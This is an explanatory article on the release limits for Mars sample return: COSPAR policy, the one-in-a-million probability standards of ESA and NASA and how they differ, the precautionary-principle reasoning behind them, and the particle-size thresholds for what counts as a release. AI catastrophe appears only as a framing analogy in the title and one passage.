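# Near-zero release standards for Mars sample return, and whether AI could be held to one

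## What Mars sample return is and what the rules require

Mars sample return means collecting rock, soil and air on Mars and bringing them to Earth, where scientists can study them with equipment that no rover could carry. NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA) spent years planning such a mission together, and China is preparing one. Scientists want the samples mainly because Mars once had lakes and rivers and may have had microbes. If anything on Mars is alive, or biologically active in some other way, a returning spacecraft could carry it into Earth's environment. This is called back contamination. Forward contamination is the spread of Earth's microbes to another world, and the rules against both are called planetary protection.

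In *2025 ESF MSR study*, a summary written for ESA, Stoll (2026) reports that reviewers thought it very unlikely that samples from the NASA-ESA campaign would contain anything living. However, they could not rule it out and found no reason to relax the precautions.

Some people hold that any chance of certain catastrophes is unacceptable, including a global catastrophe caused by AI. They still need to decide what someone would have to show before going ahead, and with how much certainty. Space agencies have written down an answer for Mars samples, which specifies a particle size, a probability and a number of years. The treaty and international policy behind it give no such figure for returned samples.

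### From rover tube to laboratory

No spacecraft has brought anything back from Mars. The most developed plan is a joint one by NASA and the European Space Agency. NASA has since dropped it, but the plan's steps still show where Martian material could escape.

The first step is under way. NASA's rover Perseverance landed on 18 February 2021 in Jezero, a crater about 45 kilometres wide that scientists think once held a lake. It drills cores from promising rocks and seals them in tubes. It has left some of the tubes on the ground and carries the others.

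A second spacecraft would then land with a small rocket, the Mars Ascent Vehicle. NASA Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *NASA Will Inspire World When It Returns Mars Samples to Earth* described the plan in 2022. Perseverance would drive its tubes to the lander, with two small helicopters on standby to fetch tubes from the ground, and a robotic arm from ESA would load them. In January 2025 NASA kept the basic plan but made the rocket smaller, proposed to study two ways of landing it, and settled on a single container for 30 tubes.

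The rocket would put that container into orbit around Mars, where ESA's Earth Return Orbiter would catch it with a capture and containment system that NASA was to supply, then head for Earth. Near Earth, the orbiter would release a capsule, the Earth Entry System, which would land. Crews would take the capsule to a sample receiving facility, a laboratory where scientists could test the contents for danger without letting them out. According to ESA's *Planetary Protection*, the agency planned safety reviews before the orbiter launched, before it began its return journey and before it released the capsule.

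The meeting in Mars orbit matters most for protecting Earth, because the container has been on the Martian surface and the orbiter has not. If the orbiter can take in the container and seal it without picking up any Martian dust, then nothing that comes to Earth uncontained has touched Mars, directly or indirectly. Engineers call this breaking the chain of contact. The difficulty is that dust clinging to the outside of the container may end up outside the seal. NASA's 2025 revision included a new way of loading the tubes that would keep dust from building up on the container's exterior, which the agency counted as simplifying its planetary protection work.

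### The treaty and the COSPAR policy

The rules derive from Article IX of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which requires member states to avoid harmfully contaminating other worlds when exploring them, and to avoid "adverse changes in the environment of the Earth" from extraterrestrial matter. States must adopt "appropriate measures" where necessary to do this. The article does not specify how large a change counts as adverse, how likely such a change is allowed to be, or which measures are appropriate. Article VI makes each state responsible for the space activities of its companies as well as its agencies, so the same duty would apply to a private Mars mission.

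The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR) is an international scientific body that fills in some of what the treaty leaves open. COSPAR (2026) offers its *Policy on Planetary Protection* as a non-binding standard that states can follow to comply with Article IX. The current version, published in January 2026, adds guidelines for icy moons and similar bodies and otherwise contains only editorial changes.

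COSPAR sorts missions into five categories. The first four cover the outward journey and range from missions to bodies of no interest for the study of life (Category I) to landings on places such as Mars, where microbes from Earth could spoil the search for life (Category IV). Every mission that brings material back is assigned Category V in addition to its outward category.

Within Category V, COSPAR separates "unrestricted Earth return", for bodies that scientists agree have no native life, from "restricted Earth return", for all others. Samples from the Moon or Venus are unrestricted. For asteroids, comets and icy worlds, the mission team must use the available evidence to answer six questions, including whether the body never had liquid water, whether radiation has sterilised it, and whether an equivalent amount of its material already falls to Earth naturally as meteorites. The team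 must contain the sample only if all six answers are "no" or "uncertain". COSPAR places Mars in the restricted class without requiring these questions.

For a mission in that class COSPAR lays down the following:

- The returning spacecraft must not suffer a destructive impact. COSPAR calls this prohibition absolute.
- All unsterilised hardware that directly touched Mars must stay contained throughout the return, and so must the samples.
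- The mission must have a method of breaking the chain of contact.
- Scientists must examine the samples promptly and under strict containment. Nobody may distribute any portion until it has passed through a programme of tests for life and biological hazard, or through a proven sterilisation process.
- If the tests reveal something that is not from Earth and can replicate, the sample stays contained unless an effective process sterilises it.

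COSPAR also says that if the team has no way to sterilise the sample and thinks the containment system has been compromised on the way back, it should abandon the sample, and the spacecraft carrying it should not return to the Earth or the Moon. The rule includes the Moon because COSPAR treats the Earth, the Moon and all artificial objects in orbit around them as one environment, so that people can keep travelling freely between them. A leaking container therefore should not be taken to a space station in lunar orbit either.

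On the outward leg, either the whole lander or at least the parts that handle the samples may have no more than 30 bacterial spores on their surfaces. This limit protects the science and, indirectly, the later release of the samples, because a microbe carried from Earth to Mars and back could be mistaken for a Martian one and keep all the samples in containment.

COSPAR sets numerical limits on the probability of contaminating other worlds, but not on the probability that material returned to Earth escapes. By default, the probability of contaminating a planetary body should be no more than one in a thousand over at least 50 years. For environments beneath the surface of icy worlds that might be warm enough for Earth's microbes, it should be below one in ten thousand over 1,000 years. COSPAR ranks protecting Earth as the highest planetary protection priority in Mars exploration, but its policy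 for this uses the words "absolute" and "containment" without giving a probability. Engineers cannot design a seal to meet a word like "absolute", so the agencies have had to supply a number themselves.

### The number in the European standard

Europe's limit is in ECSS-U-ST-20C, the planetary protection standard that the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) issued on 1 August 2019. Under requirement 1430033, the probability that a single unsterilised Martian particle 0.01 micrometres or more in diameter escapes into the terrestrial environment must be no greater than one in a million (1 × 10⁻⁶) for the first 100 years after launch from Mars.

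The particle size in the requirement, 0.01 micrometres, is a hundred-thousandth of a millimetre, less than a tenth of the width of the smallest free-living microbe on record. ECSS extends "particle" beyond Martian soil to flight hardware exposed to material from Mars, so a flake of paint from the container counts. ECSS limits escapes whether or not they do any damage, since nobody knows how to estimate the damage. A sterile-looking grain of basalt that landed in a desert would violate the requirement as much as a living cell would.

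The phrase "a single particle" needs some care. Someone could take it to mean that each particle has its own allowance of one in a million. On that reading the limit would protect nothing. A mission that carried a billion particles could expect to lose about a thousand of them and still comply:

10⁹ particles × 10⁻⁶ per particle = 10³ releases

The sensible reading is that the probability of releasing even one particle must be at most one in a million for the mission as a whole. NASA's counterpart makes this explicit by referring to the release of "one or more" particles.

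The period is 100 years, though the flight lasts a few years at most, because the orbiter also comes back from Mars. It has handled the container, and after dropping the capsule it has to fly past the Earth and stay away. A dead spacecraft orbiting the Sun can cross the Earth's path again decades later, so engineers must show that the orbiter and anything else that might carry Martian dust will not return in that time.

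ECSS adds three other requirements to the limit. Engineers must class the consequences of a release as "catastrophic", the top severity level in European space safety. ECSS says it chose this label as a precaution, because so much is unknown, and does not expect a catastrophe. Engineers must also calculate the risk of release in a quantitative probabilistic risk assessment, which lists the ways the system could fail and combines their probabilities. Finally, no unsterilised part of the samples may leave containment without the approval of the agency's planetary protection authority.

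ESA's policy requires its missions to comply with COSPAR's guidelines. ECSS turns the guidelines into requirements, and each project tailors these to its own spacecraft. ECSS took its particle size and probability from the European Science Foundation (2012), whose study group ESA had consulted on sample return. In 2023 an ESA safety panel concluded that this advice needed updating. The resulting review, which Stoll presented in January 2026, found requirement 1430033 still adequate, so the 2019 wording stands.

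### How NASA's wording differs

NASA's rules are in two documents. The higher-level one is a directive, *Planetary Protection Provisions for Robotic Extraterrestrial Missions* (2021). For restricted returns, it makes preventing harmful contamination the highest priority. The mission's sponsors must break the chain of contact and contain the samples robustly, and everyone must presume the samples are hazardous until reviewers have considered a completed safety assessment. The directive sets no limit on tolerable risk, and instead requires officials to define "an appropriate risk posture, comparative or otherwise" for each mission.

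The technical detail is in a separate standard, NASA-STD-8719.27, which requires a team to demonstrate that it will avoid harmful contamination of the Earth-Moon system through the release of one or more unsterilised particles. For the part of the mission before Earth entry, the team can contain the material, sterilise the samples before they enter the Earth-Moon system, keep contaminated hardware and samples out of that system, or combine these methods. The particles of concern are 10 nanometres or larger, the same threshold as Europe's 0.01 micrometres.

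In NASA's standard, the one-in-a-million figure appears only in a note to the containment route. Under that note, missions "may" make their case by showing that the probability of releasing one or more particles is less than 1 × 10⁻⁶ "for each phase". NASA's directive uses "shall" for obligations and "may" for permissions. If the standard follows the same convention, a NASA team could justify its containment design in some other way to a board of independent reviewers, with the agreement of the Office of Planetary Protection. In Europe, the number itself is the requirement.

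"For each phase" makes a second difference. Suppose a mission has n phases and just meets the figure in every one. The probability of a release somewhere in the mission is then at most the sum of the parts:

P(any release) ≤ n × 10⁻⁶

A limit of one in a million per phase allows a total of up to five in a million over five phases, while the European limit allows one in a million for the whole mission. This fivefold difference is probably smaller than the uncertainty in any such calculation. But if two teams with identical spacecraft applied different limits, one could honestly report that it complied and the other that it did not.

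The two texts also differ on what happens after the capsule lands. NASA attaches no probability to the landing site, the transport or the laboratory. It requires containment there, and accepts that a facility of the highest biocontainment level may be enough. The European requirement does not change at landing, so read literally, its 100 years continue while the tubes are in a laboratory. The European period also starts at launch from Mars, while NASA's starts when the container begins its trajectory towards Earth, but this difference would matter only if the container spent a long time in Mars orbit.

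NASA (2026) listed both documents as current in a January 2026 update for COSPAR's panel, but the directive was due to expire on 24 September 2026. A renewed version or a replacement will therefore govern the next American attempt to fetch samples.

### Where the missions stand

No mission has had to meet these limits. According to slides published by the National Academies, nobody has flown a restricted Earth return under current NASA or COSPAR policy; the Apollo crews who were quarantined followed older procedures. The NASA-ESA campaign came closest, with its engineers having developed extensive requirements for containment hardware and submitted preliminary plans to NASA's Office of Planetary Protection.

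The programme then ran into rising costs and delays. In 2022 the agencies expected the samples on Earth in 2033. Leonard David's *NASA kick-starts a fresh push to bring Mars samples home* (2026) reports that an independent review later estimated a cost of about $11 billion and arrival in 2040, which NASA found too expensive and too late, and that another group thought the samples could arrive in 2035 for $8 billion. The January 2025 redesign was meant to save the programme, and NASA expected to confirm a design in the second half of 2026. Instead the agency suspended the joint programme and then cancelled it, according to *NASA* (2026), a report in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea. Anderson (2026), in *Mars Sample Return*, also blames the growing budget and the long wait.

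NASA has since started planning again. On 9 November 2026 Tiffany Morgan, who directs its Mars Exploration Program, announced the Perseverance Sample Retrieval Architecture, a study of how to fetch the tubes that the rover has filled. A team will start work in January 2027 and deliver its final report in the winter of 2027–2028. It will assess the proposed mission's requirements, review lessons from the earlier effort and look at what NASA could buy from industry. A design, a budget and a launch date would have to come later. ESA's position depends on NASA's because its orbiter was to catch a container launched by an American rocket, which does not yet exist.

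China may well be the first country to bring samples back from Mars. UA.News' *NASA launches initiative to return samples from Mars*, citing the China National Space Administration, gives a tentative launch date of 2028 for the Tianwen-3 mission, which would use two Long March-5 rockets and return about 500 grams of Martian material in 2031. Its summary of the plan does not mention containment. Two specialists from China, one of them affiliated with the national space administration, belong to the COSPAR panel that endorsed the 2026 policy. Under that policy, Tianwen-3 would be a restricted Earth return, like any other mission that brings back Martian material. But the one-in-a-million figure comes from European and American agency standards that do not bind China. Unless the Chinese authorities adopt it or something like it, the first Martian samples to reach Earth could arrive under a different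 limit or no numerical limit.

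## Why the rules limit releases and not harm

The strictest possible rule for Mars samples is to run no risk at all. The astronomer Carl Sagan took that position in *The Cosmic Connection* (1973), arguing that the danger from Martian organisms is probably small, but that nobody should run even a small risk with so many lives. He returned to the subject in the magazine *The Planetary Report* (1994), whose editors introduced his article as addressing a question that no one could answer definitively. The same issue included a defence of NASA's quarantine of Moon rocks. Everyone had guessed, correctly, that the Moon was lifeless, but policymakers still had to deal with "a very low probability of a very great danger".

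Few people who have worked on the rules for Mars dispute that description, but they disagree with Sagan about what to do. If nobody can rule out the danger, banning all risk means banning sample return, and neither NASA nor ESA has done that. Their rules limit the chance that material escapes, whatever would happen next, and don't set a tolerable level of harm.

The European Science Foundation's *Mars Sample Return backward contamination*, the 2012 advice behind Europe's limit, gives the fullest argument for this approach. ESA had asked the foundation how sure engineers should be that no Martian life form would get into Earth's biosphere, and the foundation gave the question to twelve experts from several disciplines.

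### The part of the risk that nobody can estimate

The group took its definition of risk from a 1981 paper by Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, who divided risk into what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The release limit covers an escape and its probability but not its consequences.

When regulators know the consequences of a hazard, they can weigh them against the benefits. For example, governments know enough about how the insecticide DDT harms people and ecosystems to restrict it while still allowing its use against the insects that spread malaria.

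The same exercise takes a lot of data for an escaped microbe. The European Science Foundation points to a draft risk assessment for a high-containment laboratory at Boston University, which modelled what might follow if one undetected infection reached the public. The modellers ran 500,000 simulations for the virus that causes SARS. The virus passed to at least one member of the public in 38% of them, to at least 100 in 8.8%, and to at least 1,000 in 0.2%. Models of this kind need figures for the length of the incubation period, how easily the disease passes between people and what share of patients die, and nobody can supply any of these for a Martian microbe.

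Nobody knows whether Mars has life. If it does, nobody can say how likely a sample of a given size is to contain some, or how a Martian organism would interact with life on Earth. The group compared this uncertainty with that about the electromagnetic fields from mobile phones. Scientists were unsure of the fields' long-term effects on health, but they knew to look for a type of brain cancer, so they knew which studies to run. With Mars, scientists don't know what to look for. They also can't learn step by step, as researchers in synthetic biology can, because the material would all arrive in one capsule.

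Biologists have reasons to think the danger is low. Mars is cold and dry, while most of Earth is warm and wet. Oxygen poisons organisms that have not evolved defences against it, and a newcomer would have to compete with the microbes already here. Human pathogens must grow at 37°C, and Mars seldom gets warmer than 20°C. Microbes that live without an animal host rarely cause disease in people, and those diseases don't pass from person to person.

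But the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, whom the group quotes, saw a "conceptual impasse". A Martian parasite would have no adaptations for living in a host from Earth, which makes infection less likely, but our immune systems would also be unprepared for the parasite, which could make an infection harder to fight.

Advisers to the American government have come to similar conclusions. In 1997 a National Academies committee wrote in *The Potential for Large-Scale Effects* that a sample was unlikely to contain a living organism, and that an escaped organism was less likely still to do harm, but it would not call either chance zero. In 2009 the Academies' National Research Council again found that the potential for large-scale harm was low but "not demonstrably zero". It said it recommended strict containment to be deliberately conservative, not because of anything it expected to find in the samples.

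"Low" here is a summary of expert opinion. The European group accepted that it is not a probability in the sense of a frequency, since there is no series of past sample returns to count. If probabilities are degrees of belief, the experts could still put a number on their opinion, and the agencies could then limit the estimated harm directly. A workshop the foundation held in January 2012 gave a reason not to do so: there are no experts on Mars biology, so a consensus is hard to reach and "harder to justify". That reason is in some tension with the workshop's own reliance on a scientific consensus that the risk is very low.

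A better reason, to my mind the group's strongest even though it did not put it this way, would be that such estimates change.

 

According to the National Research Council, discoveries on Mars and in extreme environments on Earth between 1997 and 2009 strengthened the case that Mars could support life. Engineers who had used the beliefs of 1997 to design a container that met a limit on harm would have had to start again. A limit on escapes doesn't depend on how likely life on Mars seems.

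### From an escape to a disaster

The European Science Foundation lists the steps that would have to happen in sequence before Martian life did serious damage. The sample or the surface of the spacecraft would have to carry a living organism or something like a virus. An unsterilised particle would have to get out. The organism would then have to survive on Earth, multiply, and spread far enough to meet a vulnerable species. Finally, it would have to cause disease, crowd out native species or upset an ecosystem in some other way. The foundation draws these steps as a flowchart in which a "no" early on ends the sequence.

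As probabilities, the steps form a product, in which the bar means "given that":

P(damage) = P(O) × P(R | O) × P(S | O, R) × P(M | O, R, S) × P(D | O, R, S, M) × P(H | O, R, S, M, D)

Here O means that an organism is present, R that a release occurs, S that the organism survives, M that it multiplies, D that it disperses and H that it does harm. Each factor is the probability of one step, given all the earlier steps.

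Multiplying small guessed probabilities for each step could understate the total probability because the steps are related. A Martian microbe that could cope with oxygen and warmth would also be more likely than most to be able to reproduce here, so the probabilities of the later steps could be much higher than they would seem in isolation.

The release limit applies only to R. Engineers can estimate this factor from design data and from what they know about the conditions of the flight. A broken seal lets dust out whether or not the dust is alive, so they can do the calculation without any biology. The other factors all depend on Martian organisms that nobody has seen. They can be gathered into a single unknown, h, the harm given release:

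P(damage) = P(R) × h

The probability that a release causes damage, h, can't be more than 1. So if the probability of a release, P(R), is at most one in a million, the probability of damage is also at most one in a million. If only one release in a thousand caused damage, that probability would be at most one in a billion. The rule therefore limits the probability of damage without anyone having to estimate h, which biologists could get wrong.

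The limit is also cautious because it counts even lifeless particles. But it treats all releases alike, although where a release happened could matter a great deal. The foundation's group thought the effect would be greatest at a breeding site of an important species and least in a desert. A capsule that broke up high in the atmosphere would scatter a small amount of material over a wide area, while a leak from a laboratory would start at a single point.

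Pathogens from Earth show how large h can be for some organisms in some places. In 1952 someone released the myxoma virus on one estate in France, and within two years it had killed 90% of the country's wild rabbits.

The group chose examples like this to illustrate how events could unfold, and stressed that it did not expect such organisms in a Mars sample. The virus could already infect rabbits, whereas a Martian organism would have no history with any host on Earth. The group thought the mildest outcomes were probably the most realistic, but said the justification for this view was weak.

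### A reduction factor, not an acceptable risk

The European Science Foundation calls its one-in-a-million figure a "reduction factor" on a risk of unknown size, and says explicitly that the figure is not an acceptable level of risk. If a mission tipped its samples out on the ground, release would be certain, so the probability of damage would be h. A mission that meets the limit has at most a millionth of that probability. If tipping out the samples had a one in ten chance of causing damage, the limit would bring this down to at most one in ten million. The foundation doesn't know the starting probability, so it can't say what the final one is.

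It illustrates the idea with Ulysses, a NASA-ESA probe that left Earth in October 1990 to study the Sun. Ulysses got its electricity from plutonium-238, and some people feared that an accident would scatter this highly radioactive material. An American review panel calculated that the mission would add at most 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ to any individual's lifetime risk of cancer. The foundation treats this as the risk if the plutonium escaped, and multiplies it by the probability of an accident, which it gives as less than one in 100,000:

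1.5 × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁵ = 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹

This is 15 chances in a trillion. The foundation's wording is a little confusing, because it describes the second figure, 10⁻⁵, as the likelihood of an accidental release "that results in fatal cancer". The multiplication works only if 10⁻⁵ is the probability of the release alone, since otherwise it counts the probability of cancer twice.

Doctors have long experience of what radiation does to people, so the Ulysses panel could estimate both the probability of a release and the probability of harm. For Mars samples, there is a figure only for release. An agency that told the public "the risk is one in a million" would give the wrong impression, because that figure is a limit on the probability of release. The probability of harm is unknown, though it can't be higher than the probability of release.

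Someone who agrees with Sagan could object that the limit makes a disaster less likely but no smaller. If the possible loss is large enough, a one-in-a-million chance might still be too high. The arithmetic can't settle this, and the foundation turned instead to the precautionary principle.

### Four versions of the precautionary principle

The World Health Organization describes the precautionary principle as a policy for cases of great scientific uncertainty, in which people act against a potentially serious risk without waiting for the results of research. A UNESCO commission has listed conditions for using it, including a scientifically reasonable account of how harm could come about, and harm that would be serious or irreversible. The foundation's group thought that Mars samples fitted these conditions perfectly. But the principle comes in stronger and weaker forms. The group used a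 classification that the legal scholar Richard Stewart published in 2002, which runs from the least strict to the most:

- **Non-preclusion:** scientific uncertainty should not automatically prevent regulation of an activity that might do significant harm.
- **Margin of safety:** regulators should keep the activity below the level at which anyone has observed or predicted harm.
- **Best available technology:** those responsible must use the best technology available to minimise the risk, unless they show that there is no appreciable risk.
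- **Prohibitory:** regulators should forbid the activity, unless those responsible show that there is no appreciable risk.

The European Science Foundation rejected every version except best available technology. It considered non-preclusion too weak, partly because nobody could dismiss the possible harm and neither the public nor politicians would accept a mission without controls. The margin of safety version needs a known safe level to stay below, but nobody has observed a release of Martian material from a mission, let alone measured its effects.

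The foundation dealt with the prohibitory version, the closest to Sagan's position, in two sentences. It argued that nobody can show that a Mars sample presents no appreciable risk, so the principle would require cancelling the mission. This describes what the principle implies but gives no reason to think cancellation would be wrong. ESA had asked the group how well a mission should contain its samples, which assumes the mission will happen. Someone could accept everything the group said about uncertainty and still conclude that the samples should stay on Mars.

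The case against cancelling the mission has to rest on the value of the samples. The foundation's workshop said that the benefits of Mars research could range "from useful to tremendous" and that giving up the mission could mean lost opportunities. It didn't try to weigh these against the danger, and it's hard to see how it could have without an estimate of harm. People who wouldn't gain from the research would also be at risk. The group recognised that a release could affect countries with no part in the mission, and recommended an international forum, open to all of them, on the ethical and social issues.

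The best available technology version and the prohibitory version apply the same test, and a Mars mission fails it. The only difference is that the mission then goes ahead with the best protection available under the first version, but stops under the second.

The foundation took its definition of "best available" from European pollution law, which uses the term "best available technique". "Techniques" include an installation's technology and how people build, run and dismantle it. A technique is "available" if an operator can reasonably get hold of it and it is technically and economically viable in the industry concerned. The "best" technique is the most effective at protecting the environment as a whole.

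The foundation compared best available technique with a rule from radiation protection, which keeps doses "as low as reasonably achievable". That rule depends on knowing how harm varies with dose, so it is a poor fit for Mars. Best available technique limits pollution at its source, so people can apply it even when they can't estimate the damage.

Its weakness is the allowance for cost. On its own, it would let a mission go ahead with mediocre containment if nothing better was available at a reasonable price. The foundation therefore added a fixed limit of one in a million. If existing technology can't meet the limit, engineers have to develop something that can. A mission that could easily do better than the limit should do so, because the foundation wanted designers to minimise both the probability of a release and the amount released.

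The group also wanted governments to prepare for a release that happens anyway. It asked for detailed scenarios, including a release that nobody notices at first, and ways to detect unusual effects quickly and respond locally. It worried more about a slow-acting organism with unremarkable symptoms than a fast-acting one, because the slow one could spread widely before anyone realised what it was.

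### What it would take to run no risk

Leaving the samples on Mars would avoid all risk from a sample return. But scientists would lose the chance to test them with instruments too large to fly, repeat each other's experiments, and follow up surprises with methods invented after launch.

Another way is to sterilise everything before it reaches Earth, including the outside of the spacecraft. COSPAR allows this, but proving that it worked is hard. Technicians usually check by trying to grow any survivors, and the European Science Foundation notes that only a very small proportion of the microbes in nature will grow in a laboratory. If Martian life used a solvent other than water, or built its molecules around an element other than carbon, it might be hard even to detect.

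The group believed that a rigorous enough process could kill anything by breaking the chemical bonds in its molecules. But this would also break up organic molecules in the rock, which are among the things scientists most want to find. Scientists would also be unable to grow any organism they found, which the group lists as one of the reasons for bringing samples back. Even after this process, the risk would not be exactly zero, because nobody can prove that an object is completely sterile. Manufacturers of medical equipment express sterility as a very small probability that a microbe has survived.

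Scientists could also study the samples somewhere other than Earth. A rover on Mars can't do the elaborate preparation that many tests need, and the communication delay makes it hard to deal with emergencies. A laboratory in Earth orbit or on the Moon could hold more equipment, but COSPAR protects those places as well as Earth, so a leak there would raise the same concern.

A more modest option is to learn more about Mars first. The National Research Council recommended further missions to look for habitable environments, and studies of how long microbes survive in rock. These could improve the estimate of danger, but a rover that found no life would not prove that there was none. The council also pointed out that organisms in rocks and soils are unevenly distributed even at microscopic scales, so a lifeless fragment could come from right beside one that contains life.

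### The argument from Martian meteorites

Martian material would reach Earth even if the samples stayed on Mars, because asteroid impacts throw rocks off the planet and some eventually fall here as meteorites. The foundation's workshop gave this as one reason nobody can offer zero risk. The engineer Robert Zubrin, a campaigner for human missions to Mars, goes further. He argues that strict containment is unnecessary because if Martian microbes could harm life on Earth, they have already had plenty of opportunities.

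In 2009 the National Academies examined the argument and accepted much of it. About 500 meteorites heavier than half a kilogram reach Earth each year. Of 210 meteorites that people saw fall in densely populated regions between 1815 and 1960, three came from Mars. The committee rounded this to one in a hundred, which gives roughly five Martian meteorites a year.

Some of these rocks show little damage from being blasted off Mars, and passing through our atmosphere heats only their outer few millimetres. Meteorites in collections spent between 350,000 and 16 million years in space, but models suggest that about 0.01% of the ejected material arrives within a century. The committee also cited an estimate that even *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium with no special resistance to radiation, could survive for 6 million years inside a meteorite. It concluded that organisms could plausibly survive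 the trip.

The committee still rejected the conclusion that samples need no containment. Nobody knows whether any living organism has ever reached Earth from Mars, so the lack of a disaster may only mean that nothing alive arrived. There is no evidence that Martian meteorites have caused harm in modern times, but the committee couldn't rule out large effects in the distant past. It also argued that samples would be more dangerous than meteorites because they would spend less than a year in space, inside protective containers.

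The shorter journey matters less than this contrast suggests, because many meteorites arrive well within the time that a bacterium could survive, by the committee's figures. The difference in how the material leaves Mars is more convincing. A rocket launch is much gentler than an asteroid impact, so an organism too fragile to survive an impact might survive in a sealed tube. The tubes also hold rock that scientists chose because it might preserve traces of life, while an impact throws out whatever it hits.

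Meteorites are therefore some evidence that h is small, at least for hardy organisms, but they can't show that it is zero. COSPAR accepts this kind of argument for asteroids and comets, but not for Mars.

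## How small a particle counts as a release

A limit on releases works only if engineers know what counts as a release. In the late 1990s, the smallest particle that counted was 0.2 micrometres across. Today the threshold is 0.01 micrometres, a twentieth of the width and 1/8,000 of the volume. Biologists have found smaller cells since the 1990s, but most of the change came from a decision to count things like viruses as well as cells.

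### From an unknown organism to a particle

Engineers can't design a container for "Martian life" without knowing what that life would be like, so they needed a more definite requirement. In 1999 John Rummel, then NASA's planetary protection officer, drafted one for a mission that NASA was considering with CNES, the French space agency. It was to contain every particle above a certain size. A European Science Foundation study group that included Rummel endorsed this approach in 2012.

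A barrier that stops everything above a given size will stop any organism larger than that, or any organism lodged in a larger dust grain or piece of rock, even if nobody can identify it. Engineers can build such a barrier to last and can check it from a distance.

The main alternative was a gas-tight seal, which would have been harder to build and to monitor. The European Science Foundation pointed out that critical sensors are often less reliable than the process they monitor. During a capsule's entry into the atmosphere, the team would have very little time to work out whether a leak or a broken sensor had set off an alarm.

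### The smallest possible cell

The European Science Foundation's report gives two explanations for Rummel's 0.2 micrometres. The foreword credits a National Research Council workshop on the size limits of very small microorganisms, whose proceedings came out in 1999. A later chapter says Rummel used the size at which microbiologists normally filter air or liquid to call it sterile. The second explanation is more specific and seems more likely. The workshop then gave the number a theoretical basis.

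The workshop was a response to a group of scientists who suggested in 1996 that particles about 0.05 micrometres across in a Martian meteorite, ALH 84001, could be fossil bacteria. To judge whether a cell could be that small, the participants calculated that if proteins and ribosomes (the structures that make proteins) filled three quarters of a sphere that size, the rest would hold only about eight genes. They agreed that 0.25 micrometres, give or take 0.05, was a reasonable lower limit for "life as we know it". Rummel's figure of 0.2 micrometres is the bottom of that range.

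In 2012 the European Science Foundation did similar sums for very simple cells. A cell with 250 genes, half filled by its DNA, would be 0.11 micrometres across, or about 0.136 with an allowance for water. A cell that got its carbon from carbon dioxide would need about 750 genes. Three times as much DNA takes up three times the volume, but the diameter grows only with the cube root:

0.11 × ∛3 ≈ 0.16 micrometres

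The foundation's own figure is 0.156 micrometres. Allowing for water would bring this close to 0.2, and the foundation concluded that a spherical cell living independently must be at least 0.15 to 0.2 micrometres across. Because the size depends on a cube root, large disagreements about the number of genes change it only modestly.

But cells don't have to be spheres, and by 2012 biologists had found several narrower than 0.2 micrometres. *Pelagibacter ubique*, one of the most abundant microbes in the sea, is a rod 0.12 to 0.2 micrometres wide. Researchers also melted 120,000-year-old ice from Greenland, passed the water through a 0.1-micrometre filter, and grew bacteria from what came through. The foundation concluded that the old threshold was no longer valid.

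It collected these measurements, among others:

| Organism or particle | Size in micrometres |
|---|---|
| Porcine circovirus type 2, the smallest virus observed | 0.017 |
| Gene transfer agents | 0.03–0.08 |
| Hepatitis B virus | 0.042 |
| Viruses of bacteria that contain DNA | 0.05 to more than 0.2 |
| Smallest *Mycoplasma*, bacteria that cause disease in people | 0.1–0.2 |
| *Pelagibacter ubique* | 0.12–0.2 wide, 0.37–0.84 long |
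| *Thermofilum*, a microbe that lives in very hot places | 0.15–0.17 wide, 1–100 long |

Researchers once reported even smaller organisms, called "nanobacteria" and about 0.1 micrometres across, in minerals and in human blood, but later work identified them as mineral deposits.

### Two thresholds in place of one

The European Science Foundation replaced the single threshold with two, which divide particles into three bands:

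- **Below 0.01 micrometres:** a release is acceptable.
- **From 0.01 to 0.05 micrometres:** a release is tolerable only if the team shows that it cannot contain smaller particles at reasonable cost, and independent experts from several disciplines and countries agree that the release can be tolerated.
- **Above 0.05 micrometres:** a release is "not acceptable under any circumstance".

The group set the lower threshold to exclude viruses. The smallest virus observed is 0.017 micrometres wide, nearly twice the width of a 0.01-micrometre particle. (One of the group's summary passages misprints this as 0.17.) A particle below the upper threshold is unlikely to contain a whole cell, because that threshold is less than half the width of the thinnest *Pelagibacter* and half that of the smallest known parasitic bacteria.

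There is less reason to worry about viruses than about cells, because a virus can't reproduce alone. A Martian virus would need either very specific adaptations to infect cells on Earth or a living Martian host that arrived with it. The group called the risk "far lower and almost negligible" compared with that from free-living cells, but did not treat it as zero. It thought that if Mars had cells like ours, they would probably have viruses too.

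It was also concerned about gene transfer agents, which are particles that some microbes make. They look like small viruses but carry random pieces of the microbe's DNA, and they can deliver those genes to unrelated microbes without killing them. One estimate put their rate of gene transfer in the sea at more than a million times the rate previously reported for viruses there. Genes from a Martian microbe could in principle spread this way even if the microbe itself died, although nobody knows whether cells on Earth could use them.

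A mission that relied on the middle band would give up some of this protection. A particle just under 0.05 micrometres could contain a circovirus, a hepatitis B virus or one of the smaller gene transfer agents. But most viruses that infect bacteria, the kind the group considered most likely on Mars, are larger than that. Relaxing the limit would therefore reduce protection by less than the fivefold difference in diameter suggests, if Martian viruses resemble ours.

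The middle band also shows that the group was willing to relax the size requirement. A team that can't meet both the size and the probability may ask for a larger size, but the probability stays at one in a million. ECSS kept this option as a note to its requirement.

### What could be smaller still

These thresholds are based on life as we know it. Robert Walker, who writes about planetary protection on the website Science 2.0, raises the possibility of "ribocells", hypothetical early organisms with neither DNA nor proteins. In *Your Samples From Mars Need A Better Than Biosafety Level 4 Facility* (2022), he argues that recent research makes them more plausible. A cell without proteins wouldn't need ribosomes, so the workshop's calculation would not apply to it. Nobody has found such an organism, but one could be far smaller than *Pelagibacter* and still be wider than 0.01 micrometres.

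An independent scientific panel that reviewed part of NASA's sterilisation plan advised the agency to decontaminate against viruses, prions (misfolded proteins that can cause disease) and any large molecule that can pass on genetic information (Nagaraja, Domagal-Goldman and colleagues, *Independent Scientific Review of Biological Assumptions and Planned Ultraviolet Treatment*). The panel thought such a molecule was unlikely to find a host on Earth, but wanted the mission to plan for it anyway. But an average protein molecule is about 0.004 micrometres across, so one that escaped alone would be too small to count as a release.

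The group behind the 2012 thresholds expected the known minimum size of life to shrink more slowly than it had over the previous 15 years, but warned that a discovery could prove this wrong. It recommended regular reviews of both the size and probability thresholds.

### The 2025 review

The next review, thirteen years later, kept both thresholds. According to Stoll, the reviewers want them reassessed periodically as synthetic biology, environmental microbiology and the science of airborne particles advance.

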